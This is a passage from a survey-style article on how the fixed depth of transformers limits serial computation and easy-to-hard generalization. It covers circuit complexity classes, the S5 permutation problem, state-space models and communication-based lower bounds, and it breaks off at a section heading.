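# Limits on serial computation and the transfer of skill from easy to hard problems

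## Serial computation and transfer from easy to hard problems

A machine-learning model shows easy-to-hard generalization when it solves hard problems after training only on easier ones. This depends partly on the training data and partly on how many computing steps the model can carry out in sequence before it answers. Most of today's large language models are transformers, neural networks with a fixed number of layers, and that number limits the length of any chain of dependent steps. Some problems need longer chains as they get larger. A transformer can solve every small instance of such a problem and still be unable to solve the large ones, unless it gets more layers, repeats its layers or writes out intermediate steps.

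People want this kind of transfer because reliable labels exist mainly for easy problems. Correct answers to hard questions take expert time, and experts make mistakes. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) point to specialised physics questions that people who have or are pursuing doctorates get wrong as much as 40 percent of the time. Experiments imitate this shortage of labels by withholding the answers to hard problems. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), a study of competition mathematics, the model gets worked solutions for problems from the lower three of five difficulty levels, but only the questions from the top two. Researchers hope that a training method that works in this setting would also work on problems for which nobody can supply the answers.

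One way for a problem to be hard is to have a large serial depth, meaning the least number of computing steps that must follow one another, however many run side by side. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, illustrate this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle a solver can fill many blanks independently, so several helpers finish sooner than one. In a hard puzzle each blank waits on others. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra helpers speed up only the stack. (This is an illustration and not a theorem: a Sudoku grid has a fixed size, while the theory concerns how the number of steps grows with the problem.)

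### Layers, forward passes and written tokens

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that usually also encodes the token's position. A layer then updates all the vectors in two stages. The attention stage is the only one that moves information between positions. For each position, it scores that position and the ones before it, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes a weighted average of information from those positions into the position's vector. The feed-forward stage then applies a small network to each vector separately.

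A transformer layer processes all positions in parallel. Position 50 can use the previous layer's output at position 49, but not the current layer's. This makes transformers fast on parallel hardware, but it also limits their serial computation. A forward pass runs the input through all the layers once and produces one output token. A network with 30 layers therefore has 30 rounds of attention per pass, whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand. A fixed-depth transformer is one whose number of layers does not grow with the input and which answers immediately.

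After a forward pass, the model appends the new token to its input and runs again. A result that had only just emerged from the top layer is now available to the first layer, so all the layers can build on it. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate tokens that a model writes and reads back in this way before its final answer. According to Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, the number of layers limits how many serial steps a model can take when it answers at once, while writing T tokens allows about T serial steps. Unlike the number of layers, T can grow with the problem.

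### Circuits

Theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits to work out what a fixed number of parallel rounds can achieve. A circuit is a loop-free network of gates. Its inputs are bits, and each gate computes one bit from the bits that feed it. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. The size of a circuit is the number of its gates (some definitions count the inputs too). Its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through on its way to the output. If every gate computes its bit as soon as its inputs are ready, depth measures how long the circuit takes to run, and size measures how much hardware it needs.

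A circuit takes a fixed number of input bits, so solving a problem requires a family of circuits, one for each input length n. Complexity classes sort problems by how fast the circuits' size and depth must grow with n. "Polynomial" size means at most some fixed power of n.

| Class | What it allows | Example problem |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth, polynomial size; AND, OR and NOT gates, with any number of inputs to an AND or OR | Adding two binary numbers |
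| TC0 | The same, plus threshold gates, which report whether enough of their inputs are on | Majority: are more than half of the bits ones? |
| NC1 | Polynomial size, depth growing as the logarithm of n; gates with at most two inputs | Evaluating a logical formula whose variables all have values |
| P | Polynomial time on an ordinary sequential computer | Evaluating an arbitrary circuit on given inputs |

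How people do a task is not a reliable guide to the serial depth it requires. Children learn to add one digit at a time, carrying from right to left. But a carry reaches a given position exactly when some position to its right generates one and every position in between passes it on. A circuit can check all those possibilities at once with a layer of ANDs feeding an OR, so the depth stays the same for numbers of any length.

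AC0 circuits cannot compute majority because it requires counting, which threshold gates can do. NC1 circuits use two-input gates instead of these wide gates, but they can be deeper. An AND of 400 bits takes a single gate in AC0 but a tree of two-input gates nine levels high in NC1. Circuit evaluation, the example for P, is P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in P. Researchers believe that parallel computation cannot greatly speed up such problems.

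Each class in the table contains the one above it. Mathematicians have proved that TC0 is strictly larger than AC0. Almost everyone believes the other classes also differ, but nobody has proved it. As Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) note in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, nobody has shown, without further assumptions, that any problem in P lies outside TC0. The missing proof matters because fixed-depth transformers, under the usual assumptions about numerical precision, can compute only what TC0 circuits can.

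### Rearranging five objects

The standard test case is the permutation word problem for five objects, or S5, where the task is to find the result of applying a list of rearrangements in order. Merrill and colleagues show that the same structure appears when friends trade coins, when Python code swaps list entries, and when chess moves are recorded only by their starting and ending squares.

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) gives a small example. A rearrangement of five objects is written as five digits, which give the new places of the first through fifth objects in order. The rearrangement 42315 swaps the first and fourth objects, so it turns ABCDE into DBCAE. Applying 12534 next moves the third object to fifth place, the fourth to third and the fifth to fourth, which gives DBAEC. A single rearrangement, 32514, has the same effect as the two together,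 and finding it is one composition.

We can add two more permutations to the list: 21345, which swaps the first two places, and 23451, which moves each object one place right, except the last, which moves to the front. Working from the left takes three compositions, and each needs the result of the one before it. The first gives 32514, the second 31524 and the third 42135, which turns ABCDE into CBDAE.

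There is a faster way, because the grouping makes no difference to the result:

(a₁a₂)(a₃a₄) = ((a₁a₂)a₃)a₄

One worker can combine the first pair into 32514 while another combines the second pair into 32451. A second round combines those two and again gives 42135. For a list of 400, working from the left takes 399 compositions in sequence. Combining neighbours in pairs shrinks the list from 400 to 200, 100, 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1 in nine rounds. This still takes 399 compositions in total, but the longest chain of dependent steps is nine.

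A single lookup table for the whole list would do away with the rounds, but it would exceed the polynomial size limit in the definitions. There are 120 ways to arrange five objects, so a table for pairs of arrangements needs 14,400 entries. A table that handles four at a time needs about 207 million, and one for a whole list of 400 would need 120 to the power 400.

A cleverer shortcut exists for three objects. Li, Guo and Andreas describe how that problem reduces to two running counts, which threshold circuits can handle in constant depth. Nobody has found an equivalent for five objects, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the S5 problem is complete for NC1, meaning every problem in NC1 reduces to it. A constant-depth threshold circuit for S5 would therefore make TC0 and NC1 the same class.

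In a model with enough layers for only three rounds of pairing, each position holds the combined effect of two neighbouring permutations after one round, four after two rounds, and eight after three. The model is perfect on every list of up to eight permutations. On a list of nine, the final position combines only the last eight and has no information about the first. If the permutations are random, the missing one leaves all 120 outcomes equally likely, so accuracy falls from 100 percent to under 1 percent. This failure does not appear on training lists of eight or fewer, and training on more lists of those lengths would not fix it.

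Real networks learn something like the pairing method. Li, Guo and Andreas trained language models on lists of 100 permutations, then tested what information each layer held and which parts of it affected the answer. The models combined stretches of the list that roughly doubled in length with each layer, and the researchers found no evidence of item-by-item simulation. Accuracy was perfect up to a certain length and then dropped steeply. This resembles the three-round model above, but the drop came near length 100, the length of the training lists, so it may reflect what the models had learned more than how many layers they had.

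Varying the depth gives better evidence that depth itself was the constraint. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) trained networks of 6 to 24 layers on a closely related problem that uses only 60 of the 120 permutations. They needed about 4.8 more layers to double the length a network could handle.

### Expressible, learnable, and learnable from easy cases alone

A failure on long lists can have three quite different explanations, and much of the confusion in this field comes from mixing them up.

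A problem is expressible for an architecture if some setting of the weights solves it, whether or not training would find that setting. The theoretical claims concern a single setting that works for inputs of every length, because a large enough network could store the answers for any fixed maximum length.

A problem is learnable if training on examples, including hard ones, leads to weights that solve it. Even then, easy examples alone may not be enough, because many different weight settings can produce the same answers on all the short inputs but different answers on the long ones. Experimenters usually test whether easy examples are enough by measuring length generalization, which means correct answers on inputs or reasoning chains longer than any in training.

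Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, measured learning and length generalization separately and compared the results with seven theories of what transformers can do. To measure ordinary learning, they trained a four-layer transformer on inputs of up to 256 items and tested it on the same sizes. To measure length generalization, they trained models on inputs of at most 32 items and tested them on inputs of up to 256, using 27 combinations of model size and position encoding method.

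Transformers can express majority, they learned it, and what they learned on short strings worked on long ones. They can also express parity, the task of deciding whether the number of ones is odd, but they failed to learn it even at modest sizes. With brackets nested at most four deep, they learned the task at every size when the training data covered that size, but training on short strings carried over poorly to long ones.

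These conclusions depend on the network. With unlimited nesting of a single bracket type, the standard four-layer model succeeded only up to 64 items, even when trained on longer examples. But a network with no explicit encoding of position succeeded up to 256 items after training on at most 32, though only in one of five training runs in one of the 27 combinations. So "not learnable" in an experiment generally means that a given network did not learn the task from a given amount of data, which is much weaker than a proof that no weights exist that would solve the task.

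Altabaa and colleagues also found that predictions that a problem would be hard were much more accurate than predictions that it would be easy. This is expected, because no training method can find weights that solve a problem at every length if none exist. A proof that suitable weights do exist usually gives hand-built ones, and training may never get close to them. Even a correct prediction of failure can rest on the wrong reason. Altabaa and colleagues think this happened with parity, since the networks could not fit their training data.

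Recent tests on S5 show how easy it is to wrongly blame a model's failure on a lack of layers. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) asked a model with 27 billion parameters for the result of just two permutations. Without visible reasoning, it got 3 of 100 right, typically copying the latest permutation as its answer. Too few layers can hardly explain this, since two permutations need only one composition. When the model wrote intermediate steps, it got 96 of 100 right, and it was also correct on every list of 8, 16 and 32. Written steps supply the serial computation, but the model still has to get each one right, and it tracked the state correctly throughout only one of four lists of 256.

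The strongest current models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each solved all five documents describing 1,000 room swaps among five people by reasoning alone. Five of the ten models tested solved at most one. Sonnet's median reasoning grew from 3,092 tokens at 100 swaps to 27,661 at 1,000, roughly in proportion to the number of swaps. The samples are small, with five documents per length, but they show that models can complete a long serial task by writing out their reasoning.

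### Difficulty as people rate it

Most experiments on easy-to-hard generalization in large language models sort problems by how hard people find them and do not measure serial depth. Hase and colleagues used six such measures, of which only the number of reasoning steps resembles serial depth. The other five were school grade, expert rating, the kind of thinking required, question length and answer length.

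They compared accuracy on hard questions after training on easy data, after training on hard data, and with no training examples. Training on easy data usually gave 70 to 100 percent of the improvement that training on hard data gave. For grade-school mathematics, the easy problems had two or three steps and the hard ones six to eleven. The models in that experiment wrote out their reasoning, so they could take more serial steps on the longer problems. We can therefore infer little from the result about a model that has to answer at once.

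Later work has also tempered the general conclusion. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked questions by difficulty, based on which of several thousand language models answered them correctly, and found that human measures of difficulty mostly correlated weakly with this ranking. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on one mathematics benchmark and −0.08 on another. When they trained models on one band of difficulty and tested them on the others, training helped most on neighbouring bands and less as the gap widened, and sometimes a model did worse than with no training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) similarly cautions that chess puzzles people find easy can be hard for a model, and the reverse.

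A question can be hard for people because few of them know the answer. Historians may not know the capital of a minor medieval duchy, but a model that has stored the fact only needs to retrieve it. Conversely, following five cups through 400 swaps takes a person patience but no learning, yet it can be hard for a model that answers at once. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) reports that models answering at once scored 14 to 40 percent on grade-school word problems, but 69 to 82 percent on a test whose subjects run up to professional law.

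Large searches are hard because of the total amount of work they require. If a puzzle has an enormous number of candidate solutions, a solver could in principle check them all in parallel, because no check depends on another. Liu and colleagues therefore restrict their argument about serial computation mainly to problems within P, and say that beyond P the main obstacle is the exponential amount of computation.

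Serial depth also describes a problem in general, so it can mislead about a particular instance. A list of 400 permutations is easy for anyone who notices that 390 of them leave everything in place. One of Lee's 1,000-swap documents happened to end with everyone back in their original room, so a model could have answered correctly by ignoring the swaps and repeating the starting positions.

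## Proofs that rest on an unproved assumption about circuits

The best-known limit on fixed-depth transformers combines two theorems. The first is that such a transformer can compute only what TC0 circuits can, and the second is that the S5 problem is complete for NC1. If TC0 and NC1 are different classes, as theorists conjecture, then no fixed-depth transformer solves S5 on lists of every length.

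### Turning a transformer into gates

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, prove the first theorem by replacing a transformer with gates, one piece at a time. They assume that each vector has at most c log₂ n bits, where n is the number of input tokens and c is a constant. With 1,024 tokens and c = 2, a vector has at most 20 bits.

Any function of so few bits has a small, shallow circuit, because the circuit can be a lookup table. Twenty bits can form about a million patterns, which is 1,024 squared. The circuit has three levels: NOT gates on the inputs, one AND gate per pattern that turns on only for that pattern, and one OR gate per output bit that combines the AND gates for patterns where that bit should be 1. The number of gates grows roughly as n to the power c. A function of two vectors needs about a trillion patterns in this example, which is impractical to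 build but still polynomial. If a vector could hold n bits, the table would need 2ⁿ patterns and the argument would fail.

A transformer layer then becomes five groups of gates:

1. For every pair of positions, a table computes the attention score from the two vectors. This takes three levels, with all pairs in parallel.
2. For each position, a circuit adds up its n scores. Call the depth of this addition d⊕.
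3. A table divides each score by that total and multiplies the corresponding vector by the result, in three levels.
4. A second addition sums the n weighted vectors, at depth d⊕ again.
5. A table computes the feed-forward stage from the attention results and the position's old vector, in three levels.

The additions need threshold gates because n numbers together have far too many bits for a lookup table. Merrill and Sabharwal convert the floating-point numbers to whole numbers by shifting them, add those exactly, and round the total back to the allowed precision. The exponents are so short that the shifted numbers have only polynomially many bits. Threshold gates can count the ones in every binary column at once, and classical constructions compute the sum from those counts in a constant number of levels.

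Turning the tokens into vectors takes three more levels, so a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2d⊕)d. For 30 layers that is 273 + 60d⊕. The input length n does not appear in the formula, so a longer input makes the circuit wider but not deeper.

Conversely, Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer with 2d layers that evaluates any threshold circuit of depth d given in its input. It uses two layers for each level of the circuit. In the first, each token that represents a wire retrieves the value of the gate that the wire comes from. In the second, each gate averages the values on its input wires and compares the fraction of ones with its threshold.

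### What the theorem assumes

Under the precision assumption, a vector can hold the index of any position in the input but not the whole input. Earlier proofs assumed infinite precision to show that transformers can compute anything a computer can. Real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits per number, which is more restrictive than log n bits for long inputs. With constant precision, the limit on what transformers can compute drops to AC0.

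Merrill and Sabharwal make a mild assumption about attention. They allow any scoring function that a program can compute in logarithmic memory, which includes the standard softmax. Some earlier limits applied only to hard attention, where each position attends just to the highest-scoring positions.

Uniformity concerns how the circuits for different input lengths are related. Without a restriction on this relationship, a family of circuits can solve problems that no algorithm can, because someone could wire the right answer into the circuit for each length. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore show that one program with logarithmic memory can print the right circuit for every input length n. Their theorem covers only models that answer immediately.

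*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that few of these choices matter once the input includes enough padding tokens. Padded transformers whose precision grows at least logarithmically compute exactly the problems in TC0, whether the attention is soft or hard and however wide the vectors are. Proving that none of them solves S5 is therefore equivalent to proving that TC0 and NC1 differ, which explains why nobody has proved this limit without assuming the conjecture.

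### Why five objects are enough

A circuit that tracks five objects can help evaluate a logical formula, because Barrington's proof translates the formula into a list of rearrangements. The list moves all five objects if the formula is true and leaves them where they were if it is false.

Take the formula "x AND y". Let x control the rearrangement 23451 and its reverse, 51234, and let y control 31524 and its reverse, 24153. The list has four entries:

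| Entry | If the controlling bit is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| First, controlled by x | 23451 | 12345 (nothing moves) |
| Second, controlled by y | 31524 | 12345 |
| Third, controlled by x | 51234 | 12345 |
| Fourth, controlled by y | 24153 | 12345 |

If x is false, only y's two entries do anything, and they cancel. If y is false, x's entries cancel. If both are true, y's first rearrangement comes between x's two and prevents them from cancelling. The four rearrangements together give 35214, which turns ABCDE into DCAEB, leaving no letter in its old place.

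NOT is easier because it only takes one extra rearrangement at the end to undo the "true" outcome. Everything then stays in place if the formula is true and moves if it is false. OR can be built from AND and NOT.

For larger formulas, lists replace x and y, with fixed relabellings of the five places so that the lists combine correctly. Each level of gates makes the list at most four times as long. An NC1 circuit has depth k log n for some constant k, so its list has at most n²ᵏ entries, which is polynomial. Each entry depends on a single input bit, so writing the list takes almost no computation. A constant-depth threshold circuit for S5 would therefore give one for every problem in NC1.

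The construction fails with four or fewer objects, because after three levels of nesting the four-part pattern always leaves every object in place. This is consistent with the shortcut for three objects.

### What follows for a fixed model

If TC0 ≠ NC1, any given transformer has a shortest length at which it gets some list wrong. It also fails at infinitely many longer lengths. If it failed at only finitely many, a circuit could store corrections for all of them, which would contradict the assumption.

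One wrong list in a trillion would hardly matter, but for S5 the failure is much broader. Take any list a₁, a₂, a₃ and pick random rearrangements r₁, r₂ and r₃. Now give the model a disguised list, in which r⁻¹ means the reverse of r:

a₁r₁, r₁⁻¹a₂r₂, r₂⁻¹a₃r₃

Each entry is now completely random. The middle r's cancel, so the result is the true answer followed by r₃, which is easy to undo. If a model got 60 percent of random lists right, it would get any particular list right under 60 percent of its disguises. A majority vote over many disguises would then almost never be wrong, and voting is just what threshold gates do. So accuracy on random lists cannot stay at 60 percent as they get longer. (This argument needs the version of the conjecture that allows a separately designed circuit for each length.)

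Other problems are at least as hard as S5. One is directed graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one point to another along one-way arrows. A list of rearrangements can be drawn as a graph, with a row of five points for the five places at the start and another row after each rearrangement. An arrow runs from each point to the point in the next row that marks where its object goes. An object ends up in fourth place exactly when a path leads from its starting point to the fourth point of the last row.

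The harder the problem, the less the argument has to assume:

| Problem | Complete for | A fixed-depth transformer fails if |
|---|---|---|
| S5; evaluating a logical formula | NC1 | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Connectivity without arrows | L (logarithmic memory) | TC0 ≠ L |
| Connectivity with arrows | NL (logarithmic memory plus lucky guesses) | TC0 ≠ NL |
| Evaluating a circuit | P | TC0 ≠ P |
| Satisfying a logical formula | NP | TC0 ≠ NP |

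Each class in the table contains the one above it, so if any of these inequalities holds, all those below it hold too. Even the last is unproved. However, Eric Allender proved unconditionally in 1999 that the permanent lies outside TC0, although under a stricter definition of uniformity than the one Merrill and Sabharwal use. The permanent is a sum of products over all ways of picking one entry from each row and column of a matrix.

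### State-space models

State-space models such as S4 and Mamba are an alternative to transformers that seems to avoid the problem. They keep a running state and update it at each token:

hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ

Here h is the state, x is the input, and A and B are matrices. Merrill and colleagues prove that the common designs stay within TC0, even though the update appears to perform one serial step per token.

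Unrolling the formula shows why. The state after i tokens is a sum over all the inputs so far, each multiplied by every A that came after it. Threshold circuits can compute the sum, so the difficulty is in the product of the A's. In S4, A is the same at every step, so the product is a power of one matrix. In Mamba, A depends on the input but is diagonal, so the product splits into separate products of ordinary numbers. TC0 circuits can compute both kinds of product. The models' designers had argued that such models could simulate any recurrent network, but their argument allowed an unlimited number of layers.

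A small change, letting A be any matrix that depends on the input, removes the limit and makes one layer enough for S5. This works because a rearrangement of five objects is a 5 × 5 matrix with a single 1 in each row and column, and applying several in order means multiplying their matrices. Merrill and colleagues built such a model, and it learned the 60-permutation version with one layer, as did an ordinary recurrent network. S4, Mamba and transformers did not learn it with a fixed number of layers. They also did worse than recurrent networks on simpler tracking problems for which nobody has proved a limit, so their failure may have had other causes too.

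*The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) extends the result to numbers with polynomially many bits, so higher precision does not remove the limit for Mamba. *M²RNN* (2026) cites the limit as a reason to return to recurrent language models with non-linear updates. It places S5 "strictly outside" what transformers and these state-space models can express, but omits the condition that TC0 ≠ NC1. The abstract of Merrill and colleagues' paper also omits it.

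Merrill and Sabharwal suspect a general trade-off in which any architecture as parallel as the transformer has similar limits. The modified state-space model is consistent with this because multiplying its matrices in neighbouring pairs takes more rounds as the list grows, whereas a transformer layer's depth stays constant.

### The conjecture in December 2026

Whether TC0 equals NC1 was an open question on 10 August 2026, according to *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems. AI systems have since settled several famous questions in complexity theory. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of OpenAI's results as of 7 October, contains 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science. One of them shows that randomness adds no power to computation in logarithmic memory, but none separates TC0 from NC1. The larger results of October and November do not settle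 the question either.

In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, and Anthropic followed with its own proof. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula with three-part clauses, takes time 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm's exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. The refutation concerns the running time of sequential algorithms for a problem that may well lie outside P. Every problem in NC1 already has a fast sequential algorithm, and the open question is whether constant-depth circuits are enough to solve those problems.

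There is an indirect connection, because faster satisfiability algorithms for a type of circuit can lead to proofs of what those circuits cannot do. According to another catalogue entry, *Extend the nontrivial-SAT frontier past ACC0∘THR*, a modest improvement over brute force for threshold circuits of depth three would suffice for a new bound against TC0. The new algorithm does not provide that improvement. The usual translation of a circuit into clauses adds about one variable per gate, so a circuit with 100 inputs and 10,000 gates becomes a formula with about 10,000 variables, and trying all settings of the 100 inputs is faster than running the algorithm on that formula. The resulting bound would also concern a class far larger than NC1.

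On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. They showed that circuits of addition and multiplication gates need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent. Fortnow stresses in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones, which can manipulate individual bits. The result therefore does not imply its Boolean counterpart. Even that counterpart, which would concern the permanent and other counting problems, would leave open whether TC0 equals NC1.

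The next day OpenAI proved that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n²·²⁵/2 multiplications or divisions. William Gasarch notes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that this bound, too, is unproved for Boolean circuits. The bound also counts gates, while the question here is about depth. Matrix multiplication needs little depth, because a circuit can compute all the products in parallel and then add them up.

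The same paper does contain a lower bound for Boolean circuits that solve element distinctness, which means deciding whether all the items in a list differ. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, describes it as the first bound of its kind to grow faster than linearly. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) gives a computer-checked version, which shows that ordinary circuits of two-input gates need at least on the order of n(log n)^η gates, for some unspecified η > 0. But element distinctness cannot separate TC0 from NC1, because it is in AC0, since a constant-depth circuit can compare every pair of items in parallel.

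### A small gap in the wire count

A bound that looks almost as modest could give a separation if it applied to the right problem. In 1997 Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Michael Saks proved that a threshold circuit of depth d needs about n to the power 1 + c⁻ᵈ wires to compute parity, with c ≈ 2.41. At depth five and a million inputs, the bound is only about 19 percent more wires than inputs, ignoring constant factors. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed in 2019 that bounds of this form would prove TC0 ≠ NC1 if they held for an NC1-complete problem and for every c above 1. With c = 1.1, a circuit with the same depth and number of inputs would need over 5,000 wires per input.

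Such small bounds can have large consequences because the S5 problem can be split into smaller copies of itself. Suppose a constant-depth circuit solved lists of length n with n³ gates. A list of a million would take 10¹⁸ gates. But we could cut the list into blocks of 100, solve each block with a million gates, and repeat the process on the 10,000 results. Three rounds would take about 10¹⁰ gates in total, at three times the depth. Smaller blocks bring the size closer to linear, and the depth stays constant for any fixed target. So if S5 had constant-depth circuits of any polynomial size, it would also have nearly linear ones, and ruling out the nearly linear ones would rule out the rest.

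Nobody has proved that TC0 is too weak, and there is a known obstacle. Most existing lower-bound proofs would also yield an efficient test for telling functions with small circuits from random functions. TC0 appears to contain functions that no efficient test can tell from random ones, so such a proof probably has to work differently. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thinks that the VP ≠ VNP proofs avoid the algebraic form of this obstacle by diagonalization, which constructs a problem that differs from everything on a list. Fortnow does not yet see a technique in them for ordinary computation.

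Confidence in the conjecture is partly a matter of judgement. Much of the case for it is that people have looked for a constant-depth shortcut and found none, and the case for the exponential time hypothesis was similar. Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP fell only from 97 to 95 percent after the refutation, and rose to 96 after the VP ≠ VNP result. The limit on circuit evaluation is safer than the one on S5, because it would still hold if TC0 = NC1, as long as TC0 ≠ P.

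### A limit without a length

Even if the conjecture is true, it does not establish the length at which a particular model fails. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that their negative results hold for large enough inputs, and that a transformer may easily solve the same problems when the inputs are small. This objection is strong for S5, because if each round of pairing took one layer, 30 layers would handle a list of about a billion rearrangements. The theorem could therefore apply to a model that is never given a prompt long enough for the limit to matter.

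The usual reply is that trained networks fail much earlier and that adding layers postpones the failure, as in the experiments where about 4.8 more layers doubled the manageable length. These results are evidence about the weights that training produces, and the same networks might have handled greater lengths with better weights.

Pairing works for rearrangements only because they can be grouped in any way. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for evaluating an arbitrary circuit, where each level depends on the one before. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses two layers per level, so a 30-layer model built that way handles 15 levels, and a circuit with 16 levels fits easily into a prompt. This makes failure at ordinary prompt lengths plausible but doesn't prove it, since a cleverer construction might let 30 layers handle 16 levels.

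The theorem is more useful for ruling out remedies. If the conjecture holds, neither better training nor a polynomial increase in width can make a fixed-depth transformer solve the S5 word problem at every length.

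## Proofs that need no assumption: composing functions in few layers

Limits on how much information a layer can move are much easier to prove than limits on what circuits can compute. Attention, the stage that moves information between positions, runs several copies of its mechanism, called heads, in parallel. With H heads, d numbers per head and p bits per number, one layer delivers about Hdp bits to each position. If a position needs more than that, no choice of weights lets the layer deliver it, whether or not TC0 equals NC1.

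### One layer

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, apply this idea to function composition. Their example is a prompt that lists facts such as "the mother of John is Helen", then facts such as "Helen is a doctor", and finally asks for the profession of John's mother. The first list describes a function g, the second a function f, and the answer is f(g(x)), where x is John. If each list has n entries with n possible values, a single layer cannot answer every such question when

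H(d+1)p < n log₂ n.

The proof involves three people. Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and all three know x. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other, and Xavier has to work out f(g(x)). Grace may send as much as she likes, so she can tell him g(x). He then needs only the value of f at g(x), but Faye doesn't know g(x), so her message has to cover every value of f.

There are nⁿ possible functions f. With n = 4 that makes 256, and Faye needs eight bits to tell them apart. If she sends only seven, there are 128 possible messages, so at least two functions must share one. Those two functions differ for some input, and if g(x) is that input, Xavier can't know which answer is right. In general, Faye has to send at least n log₂ n bits.

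A one-layer transformer would give the three a way to communicate. Each head's output at the query's position is a weighted average, which splits into parts according to who owns the tokens:

(F + G + X) / (F′ + G′ + X′)

F is the weighted sum of the vectors for Faye's tokens, and F′ is the sum of their weights. The other letters are the same sums for Grace's and Xavier's tokens. Faye can compute her two parts alone, because they depend only on her tokens and the query. F consists of d numbers and F′ is one number, so she sends H(d+1)p bits for all the heads. Xavier adds the parts, divides, and computes the rest of the layer. If the layer always gave the right answer, Faye would succeed with fewer than n log₂ n bits, which is impossible.

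The proof lets the feed-forward stage compute any function, so a more powerful one would not help. Exact arithmetic would not be enough either, because *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) proves a limit for the same task by restricting the number of parameters instead of the number of bits.

The layer would need to use a name it hasn't fetched yet. One head can look up Helen's profession if the querying token already contains "Helen". Here it contains "John", so the model needs one round of attention to find Helen and another to find her profession. Peng and colleagues point out that even "where was Einstein born?" runs into this problem if the answer must appear at the last token, because "Einstein" is in an earlier one.

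For a layer with 32 heads of dimension 128 at 16 bits, H(d+1)p is 66,048, and the limit applies from about n = 5,300, which means a long but realistic prompt of about 10,600 facts. The guaranteed minimum error rate on random functions is close to zero at that point, rises to about 17 percent at n = 10,000, and always stays below one third. Real layers may well do worse, because the proof allows for the best possible encoding of the facts, and Peng and colleagues consider attention's weighted sums a very poor one. The argument covers only one layer, while large language models have dozens.

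### Several layers

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first limit of this kind for any fixed number of layers. It applies to decoder-only transformers, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Nearly all large language models work this way.

Their task, L-sequential function composition, has a starting value i₀, functions f₁ to f_L, and a query w₁ to w_{L−1}. The model has to find i_L, where

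i₁ = f₁(i₀), i₂ = f₂(w₁, i₁), i₃ = f₃(w₂, i₂), and so on.

The prompt lists the functions in reverse order as tables, with one token per entry. The starting value comes next, followed by the query in a single last token. An example with L = 3 is "which school did the 1990 mayor of Ana's birthplace attend at age 12?" The prompt would contain a table of schools by age and person, a table of mayors by year and town, a table of birthplaces, the name Ana, and finally "1990, 12".

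The order of the prompt makes this hard. A token in the table of mayors can attend to the table of schools, which comes before it. If it also had access to the age in the question, 12, it could fetch that mayor's school in advance and save a layer. But the age appears only at the end, where earlier positions cannot attend to it, and the tables are too large for a token to store the answers for every possible age.

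Chen and colleagues prove that an L-layer decoder cannot solve the task whenever

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where n is now the length of the prompt. (L may even grow very slowly with n.)

In the proof, each table belongs to a player, and two more players hold the starting value and the query. Each layer corresponds to one round of messages. A player sends what it knows to every player earlier in the prompt, and each replies with at most 2Hdp bits for each of the sender's tokens. The earlier players then forget what they heard, because a decoder passes no information from later tokens to earlier ones. The tables are much larger towards the front of the prompt, so the later players can learn only a small part of what the earlier ones hold.

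The argument proceeds one layer at a time. After ℓ rounds, Chen and colleagues find a large collection of possible contents for the tables f_ℓ to f_L that would all produce the same messages to the players after them. Those players cannot tell the remaining versions of f_ℓ apart, so they send the same messages in the next round for every version. The replies from the tables further forward therefore don't depend on the version of f_ℓ either. There are far fewer possible sets of replies than possible tables, so at least one set is compatible with a large collection of contents for f_{ℓ+1} to f_L, and fixing that set completes the step.

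After L rounds, many versions of f_L still look identical from the last position. The values that can reach f_L cover so many of its entries that two of these versions must give different answers to some question. The model gives the same answer for both versions, so it gets at least one wrong.

### One more layer, or written steps

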